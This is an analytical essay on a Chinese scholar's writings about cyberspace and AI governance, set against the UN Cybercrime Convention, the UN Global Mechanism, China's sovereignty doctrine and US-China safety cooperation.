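The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote in December 2024. Seventy-two states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Zagaris (2025), in *Seventy Countries Sign the UN Cybercrime Convention*, lists China, Russia, Britain and the European Union among the signatories. The United States did not sign, but Global Initiative, a research group on organised crime, noted that it had not ruled out signing later. India and Norway signed in September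 2026 (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The following month, a Russian official put the total at 95, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam (*95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng*, 2026).

Governments that had split 79 to 60 over whether to negotiate a treaty accepted a common text five years later, partly because Russia made large concessions. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026) explains that Russia had also wanted the treaty to cover "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but got one about hacking and fraud, which it plans to ratify with reservations.

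Ratifying the convention is harder than signing it. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and Vietnam, which ratified in April 2026, was among the first three states to do so, according to VOV World's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification of Cybercrime Convention with UN*. The camps also still disagree. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that negotiators failed in January 2026 to agree on how civil society and other outside groups may take part in the members' meetings. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as another chance for Russia to advance its agenda of controlling information.

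The Budapest Convention has kept growing and had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Cai and Zhang see the existence of two parallel treaties as one sign of fragmentation. But the two groups of countries overlap. Britain, Sweden and Turkey, for example, are parties to the Budapest Convention and have also signed the UN convention.

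### From the OEWG to the Global Mechanism

The OEWG also achieved more than Cai and Zhang's account of a stalled process suggested. Its members adopted a final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, and Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts the agreement on a permanent forum as a major outcome of four years' work. In *Remarks by Mr. Wang Lei, Head of Chinese Delegation and MFA Coordinator*, China's chief delegate, Wang (2025), called it "a victory for multilateralism" and said the process had passed a stress test.

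At the same session Wang said the participation of companies, academics and civil society was "an important supplement but not a must", because the GGE had written the 11 existing norms of state behaviour without them. He also rejected a draft rule requiring any state that objected to a group to hold informal consultations about it. His position leaves little room for the shared responsibility that Cai called for in 2017.

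Delegates at the Global Mechanism's first plenary in July 2026 adopted the provisional agendas for 2026 and 2027 by consensus, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. The oldest disagreement remained, between states that want to carry out the existing voluntary norms and states that want binding law. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Cai and Zhang also want the UN's arrangements to be binding.

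Governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside groups that applied to attend, and the rules did not require governments to explain their objections. EU Cyber Direct does not name the governments responsible. In Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), more than 30 organisations and experts protested against what they called an unprecedented number of objections.

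The plenary also gave China a chance to act as the bridge that Cai and Zhang had in mind. Much of the argument was about two smaller working groups, one on specific security challenges and one on helping states build skills, which will first meet on 7–11 December 2026. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), China's delegate objected to letting the chair choose topics based on which had more support, saying this would turn consensus into a kind of voting. The delegate also objected to appointing the groups' facilitators without consensus, and suggested that countries that wanted to hear from NGOs could meet them in another room.

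Brazil, Oman and Kiribati, all developing countries, instead asked for the groups to draw on outside expertise. Kiribati's delegate added that the country most wanted to avoid losing the months before December to procedure. The chair, from El Salvador, seems to have shared this worry. On the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, she warned that consensus could not become "an endless negotiation over every word".

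China had a principled argument for consensus, which protects small states as well as China from large majorities. But China was further than Germany from these three countries on outside experts, which should not be true of a bridge between rich and poor countries.

I think Cai and Zhang underestimated how much governments could still agree on at the UN, but were more accurate about how little an agreement would do to reconcile the camps. In July 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still described the deficit in cyber governance as widening.

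### How outsiders rate China's influence

Chen and Gao's study is the most useful check on Cai's claims about China's contribution, because it examines how China promotes its ideas and whether others adopt them. They analysed official documents and other material from 2010 to 2023 and interviewed Chinese officials and scholars in July 2023. They identified three values that China promotes: cyber sovereignty, multilateralism and a balance between security and development. In a summary for the LSE, they say that Beijing has toned down its talk of sovereignty in recent years and put more weight on balancing security and development, which appeals to a wider audience.

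They found that China was active in internet governance. Huawei and a subsidiary sent 72 people to a March 2021 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the main body for internet standards, while Cisco sent 62 and Google 32. China also turned its annual World Internet Conference into an international organisation in 2022.

The results were more limited. A year later the organisation had 110 members, but they came from only 23 countries and regions. Some Chinese proposals at the International Telecommunication Union were of poor quality or irrelevant to the market, and an official at China's industry ministry told the researchers that the country was "still learning the rules" there. Chen and Gao conclude that China's ambition and ability to change the system fundamentally "remain modest", and that it prefers to work through existing forums. These findings support Cai's 2018 description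 of China as a constructive participant more than her description of its contributions as significant.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute is more alarmed. In *China's Cyber Vision* (2021), a report that received US State Department funding, it argues that China's internet regulator is building a new consensus on global internet governance. The funding calls for the same caution as Cai's Chinese state grants, since both governments are parties to the dispute. Chen and Gao's evidence suggests that "consensus" overstates what China has achieved outside groups of friendly states.

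But China's ideas may win support without much Chinese persuasion. In the abstract of *An attractive alternative?* (2022), Gao argues that many countries, some of them Western, now give more weight to governments and to control over data in their internet policies. The EU wants digital sovereignty to protect its market from American and Chinese technology giants. Gao thinks this could make Europeans more receptive to China's norms, despite fundamental differences between European and Chinese ideas of sovereignty.

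## What she carries over to artificial intelligence

Cai finds much the same disorder in AI governance as in cyberspace governance, but she attributes more of it to inequality. In the abstract of the 2025 overview *Global AI Governance*, she describes fragmented rules, highly concentrated technology and resources, unequal capacity to govern, and disagreement over what the rules should achieve. She writes that the United States, the European Union and China are moving apart, and that developing countries have little influence on the agenda. She offers China's approach as an alternative that balances development and security, combines technological autonomy with openness, and promotes cooperation among developing countries, including help with building their capacity.

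Cai went into more detail that month in a China Daily commentary, *Empowering AI governance* (2025). She wrote that the OECD, UNESCO and the G7 each promote their own ethical principles, without unified standards or a way to enforce them. A few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and talent, so poorer countries depend on technology that they did not design. She mentioned "data colonialism", much as she had written of "information colonisation" in 2001. She also objected that supposedly universal declarations tend to reflect Western ethics.

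By April 2026 she was less worried about the ethics. She told Wu (2026), in *AI and New Geopolitics*, that governments already shared a vocabulary of safety, accountability, transparency and human oversight, but stopped agreeing when they turned it into institutions. This is compatible with her 2025 commentary if governments use the same words for different things, but Western values would then be a smaller part of the problem than the commentary suggests.

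Her evidence for the Chinese alternative is mostly a list of activities, such as domestic rules for generative AI, support for training centres abroad and work in standards bodies. She doesn't say how many people the centres have trained, or which standards are different because of China.

### What she keeps from her cyber work

Cai herself makes two of the connections in this table. The others are inferences from the similarity between her texts.

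| Part of the framework | Cyberspace | AI | Who makes the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Bloc formation, securitisation, fragmentation | Fragmented rules, concentrated capability, unequal capacity, diverging narratives | Inferred |
| Actors | States, international organisations, companies, civil society | The same four, with companies acting partly as governors | Inferred |
| Role of the UN | Main forum, which should produce binding arrangements | Main forum, and the remedy for fragmentation | Inferred |
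| Choice of path | Each state chooses its internet policies | Each state also chooses its AI technologies | Cai, August 2026 |
| Sovereignty and cooperation | They depend on each other | They work on "complementary levels" | Cai, April 2026 |
| Development and security | Security measures in moderation | A balance between the two | Inferred |
| China's role | Bridge, rule-maker, provider of solutions | Rule developer and solution provider | Inferred |

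Only one of the three trends she named in 2023, fragmentation, is in the 2025 diagnosis. She returned to securitisation in May 2026. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) warned governments against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange.

Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, dropped the role of bridge from her account of China and named only the other two roles. Her best example of rule-making was a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which China proposed and the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024. She was also blunter about China than in her cyber work, writing that its AI sector lacked breakthrough creativity and trailed the United States by about ten months in areas such as large language models. By August 2026 she described the gap as narrowing.

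In 2024 she also complained that China lacked technological alliances and rule-making communities like NATO and the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia). This is odd, because a year earlier she had blamed exclusive groups for slowing cyber governance, and later in the 2024 article she praises China for not limiting cooperation to members. She seems to want the influence that such groups bring without their exclusiveness. That is hard to achieve, because a group that admits everyone has to deal with everyone's objections.

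Her confidence in the UN has also weakened a little. In 2024 she thought its universal membership could bring the competing rules together. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) point out that developing countries have the most say in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, and the least in technical standards bodies and export-control arrangements, where much of the real rule-making happens.

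### Companies that govern, and AI as a tool

In the abstract of her 2025 overview, Cai calls technology firms and standards bodies "quasi-governance actors". They make decisions that others have to follow, though they are not governments. For example, a company's method of testing AI models for dangerous abilities can become the industry standard before any ministry has written a rule.

This revises her 2017 account, in which states held structural power and companies had a vaguer "meta-power". The abstract of *Theoretical Responses to Algorithmic Power's Intervention in Global Governance* (2026), an article on Cai's publication list, names three sources of the new power: dominance over data, decisions that people delegate to algorithms, and standard-setting. These are much easier to observe than meta-power.

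Cai and Zhang (2025) apply principal-agent theory to AI governance in *Exploring Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Economists developed the theory for cases where one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent), who knows more about the work and may have different aims. A ministry that relies on a developer's own safety tests is in the principal's position, and the usual remedies are monitoring and penalties. The theory explains well how a company can gain authority simply by knowing more than its regulator. It fits less well where nobody delegated the task, as when OpenAI built ChatGPT without any government asking it to.

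Cai also treats AI as a tool for governing cyberspace. In the abstract of *Cyberspace Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she proposes that AI systems detect problems and respond first, while people decide on values, write the rules and answer for the results. She argues that people have to keep these jobs because AI lacks the capacity for normative reasoning and institutional foresight.

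The case for human responsibility doesn't really depend on that claim about ability, which could soon be out of date. People can be sued, dismissed or voted out of office, and that would still be a reason to hold them accountable even if AI reasoned about rules better than they did.

In the abstract of *Ontological Reconstruction and Governance Transformation of Cyberspace* (2026), Cai describes cyberspace as a domain that humans and AI form together, where actions increasingly arise inside the system instead of coming from people outside it. This makes accountability harder to assign. If one company's software agent triggers another's and a hospital network fails, people still have to answer for it, but it may be very hard to establish which people.

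### Differences within the Global South

In the 2023 cyber article, developing countries are mainly a group that needs technology and a more equal say. Cai and Guan divide them by what they can do and what they want from AI:

- **Development-first.** Most African Union members have limited infrastructure and want AI for farming, health, education and public services.
- **Rule-balancing.** The south-east Asian countries in ASEAN have moderate capability and prefer flexible regional guidelines to binding law.
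- **Sovereignty-shaping.** India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have enough money, market size or diplomatic weight to promote rules of their own.
- **External-embedding.** Pacific and Caribbean states have few regulators and little AI industry, and mostly take rule templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional organisations.

Cai and Guan measured capability with data on factors such as infrastructure, investment and talent, and judged each government's aims from its strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships. They covered about 22 countries and regions out of more than 150 economies, and they acknowledge that their capability ratings rest partly on estimates.

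They conclude that the Global South is unlikely to become an organised "third pole" in AI governance soon. They expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as the cost of computing power or data in local languages. This is more realistic than a picture of developing countries united in support of China, and it fits events in cyber governance. India and Kenya stayed out of the Dubai treaty that China signed in 2012, and Brazil and Kiribati differed from China over outside experts in July 2026.

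The most practical proposal is for "non-lock-in" clauses in contracts with foreign suppliers. A government buying an AI system would insist on being able to move its data elsewhere, change supplier, and have local engineers trained to run the system. Cai and Guan apply this to Chinese suppliers as well as American and European ones. Such clauses are a good answer to the worry that countries become dependent on whoever builds their networks. But the countries most at risk of lock-in have the least bargaining power, so Cai and Guan also want neighbouring countries to buy jointly.

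Their clauses would let the buyer's regulators audit a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour) and the origin of its training data. Two months earlier, Cai had warned against using safety checks as an excuse for "intrusive audits" of a model's weights, training data or engineering details. She was thinking of American inspectors, and a customer has a better claim to inspect a product than a rival does. But a regulator in Nairobi may well ask American or European experts to help with the audit. A Chinese company would then have to accept the kind of inspection Cai rejects or lose the contract.

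### The right to choose AI technologies

In July 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age*, which it had prepared for the UN's Global Mechanism. The ministry says that every country has the right to choose its own path in AI and the AI "technologies, products, and services" that suit its conditions. It also says that nobody should force a country to take sides, and it calls for global standards for testing the risks of large AI models.

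Chinese legal scholars had already developed similar ideas. In the abstract of *人工智能治理中的技术自主权*, Zhao Jingwu (2025) asked whether cyber sovereignty could extend to AI governance, and derived from it a right of technological autonomy. Under this right, a state could manage its own technology, choose its partners and take equivalent countermeasures against others. The ministry's text covers the first two powers but not countermeasures.

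The right to choose is useful to a government that wants Chinese equipment and is under American pressure to refuse it. Applied consistently, it also protects a government that bans Huawei from its networks, because that government is also choosing its technology in light of national conditions. The ministry's objections to "over-securitization" and "exclusionary arrangements" suggest that it would accept such a ban less readily. A right to choose also does not oblige anyone to sell, so Washington can still refuse to export the best American chips to the many countries that would choose them.

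In *Widening scope of digital and AI governance*, Cai (2026) presents the position paper as the latest step in China's policy on sovereignty. China placed the internet under its sovereign jurisdiction in a 2010 white paper and made sovereignty a principle of cooperation in a 2017 strategy. It has now moved, in her words, "from cyber sovereignty to digital sovereignty", which also covers AI development, technological choice and supply chains.

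Her main contribution is the argument that such sovereignty requires material capacity. About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, and 5G networks covered 84 per cent of the population in high-income countries but 4 per cent in low-income ones. For many developing countries, she writes, autonomy is "more a principle than a reality". She adds that the influence of China and the United States will depend partly on whether they can supply good technology without closing off the alternatives. The ministry also calls for help with capacity, but doesn't use this as a standard for judging China's own conduct.

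She then proposes three kinds of cooperation between China and the United States:

- **In emergencies,** they would share information, verify technical facts and calm crises after major cyber or AI incidents, especially those affecting hospitals, power grids, water, banking or aviation.
- **In regulation,** they would make their terms, thresholds and procedures compatible for testing large models, classifying serious incidents and disclosing vulnerabilities.
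- **At the UN,** they would help developing countries with infrastructure and safety tools, without demanding political loyalty or exclusive purchases in return.

These proposals are modest enough to be plausible. The two governments held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and their presidents agreed in May 2026 to hold more. Cai argues that cooperation can begin from a shared interest in avoiding disasters, without waiting for trust. That is probably true of an emergency hotline. Verification is harder, because investigators may need to examine a model that caused an incident, and she has ruled out intrusive inspection of weights and training data. She doesn't say what lesser access would be enough.

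### Safety and loss of control

Cai says fairly little about loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Her fullest discussion of AI safety, *Shared safety responsibility*, lists "loss of control in autonomous systems" as one topic for US–China talks, alongside fraud, cyberattacks and the use of AI in nuclear command. She gives more space to criminals and other small groups that could use AI to attack infrastructure or spread false information. She doesn't discuss how a model might come to resist correction, or how to test for this.

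Her guardrails are based on three principles. Reciprocity means that neither country writes the standards while the other submits to inspection. Boundaries keep safety rules from turning into trade barriers, and openness gives the UN and developing countries a role. All three govern relations between states, so they would help two governments talk about a dangerous system, but they don't describe how to make it safer.

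In the April interview, Wu asked Cai whether people could still control weapons that act faster than they can think. Cai answered that in missile defence or drone swarms, human control moves earlier. When people design a system, they set its goals, training data and limits, and when they deploy it, they decide where and when it may operate.

This is reasonable for a missile interceptor with one narrow job, but weaker for general-purpose AI. Cai herself wrote a month later that many risks "will not be visible at the moment of invention" and emerge only after wide use. Designers can't set limits against a danger that nobody has noticed, so her argument also needs safeguards such as monitoring after release and a way to withdraw a system quickly. The incident reporting she recommends would provide part of that.

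Other Chinese scholars have gone further into the subject. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, describes discussions between Chinese and American experts that address loss of control directly, as well as the use of AI in biology. These discussions range from agreeing on terms to building confidence. Cai's priorities partly reflect her interest in poorer countries. She and Guan write that the most pressing concerns there tend to be farming, health, education and digital identity rather than catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. But an attack or accident involving such a model could also harm countries that don't own one.

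### States, companies and the critics

Her cyber framework starts from territory, and AI companies, like cables and servers, are always in some state's territory. The most powerful AI companies are in the United States and China. The US government controls exports of advanced chips, and the Chinese government often makes AI providers pass security and content checks before a full release. A framework built around states fits these two countries fairly well.

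Elsewhere it fits much worse. Ghana's government has authority over people in Ghana who use a foreign model, but usually not over the company that trained it or the data centre that runs it. The government can block the model or set conditions for buying it, but it can't decide what the model learned. According to Cai and Guan, companies produced over 90 per cent of significant AI models in 2025. The United States accounted for $285.9 billion of the world's $344.7 billion in private AI investment, against $12.4 billion for China, though these figures leave out state money.

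Cai and Guan largely concede the problem. They write that state-centric frameworks often obscure the role of multinational technology firms, which may affect a developing country "more directly than any intergovernmental agreement". In a journal from Cai's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), they add that firms have far more power in AI governance than in traditional security. Their non-lock-in clauses are a sensible response, but the clauses work through contracts between a government and a company, which the doctrine of cyber sovereignty hardly covers.

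The Chinese government has drawn a different conclusion from the power of companies, and the ministry's position paper insists that "State governance should not be replaced by private sector governance". Cai doesn't mention this in her commentary on the paper. In 2025 she had complained that global forums often confine companies and civil society to advisory roles. China's delegates want to keep them in roughly that position at the UN.

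Critics of China's AI proposals raise the same objection. *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, faults the proposals for stressing sovereignty and state control, with little attention to non-governmental actors and few commitments on individual rights. On non-governmental actors, Cai can cite China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which invites companies, research institutes, civil groups and individual citizens to take part. She also told Wu that China has a hybrid model, in which the state coordinates strategy and private platforms help carry it out. This shows that companies are involved, but not that they have a say in the strategy.

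Her answer on rights is weaker. She accepts that the Western emphasis on control captures "a real facet of the system", but finds it insufficient because China is also pursuing growth, technological capability and stability. Those aims help explain Chinese policy, but they don't give citizens a way to challenge an AI system's decision or to object when a chatbot refuses to discuss politics.

Chinese technology can bring that second problem to other countries. The Jamestown Foundation warns that political restrictions in a Chinese model can remain after a foreign developer adapts it. Cai and Guan say more generally that most developers of "open" models publish the weights but not the training data, so users can adapt a model but cannot independently audit it or change its core behaviour. A government might therefore freely choose such a model without fully understanding it.

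In a commentary on Chinese AI diplomacy, CamTech (2025), a Cambodian university, acknowledged benefits such as technology transfer and better disaster response. But it argued that the design of China's proposals, including a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, revealed an ambition to influence how global AI governance develops. Cai would hardly deny this ambition, since she calls China a rule developer, but she defends China's initiatives as open to all. She and Guan also propose a new summit on AI and development that the G20, BRICS, the African Union, ASEAN and the Caribbean Community would host in turn. This rotation would give each host less influence than a permanent headquarters in Shanghai would give China.

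*AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, lists long-term dependency, weak oversight and the export of surveillance technology among the weaknesses of China's approach. The non-lock-in clauses address dependency and give the buyer's regulators some oversight. They don't limit surveillance, because they only protect a government from its supplier, and a government could accept all of them and still use the technology to watch its citizens.
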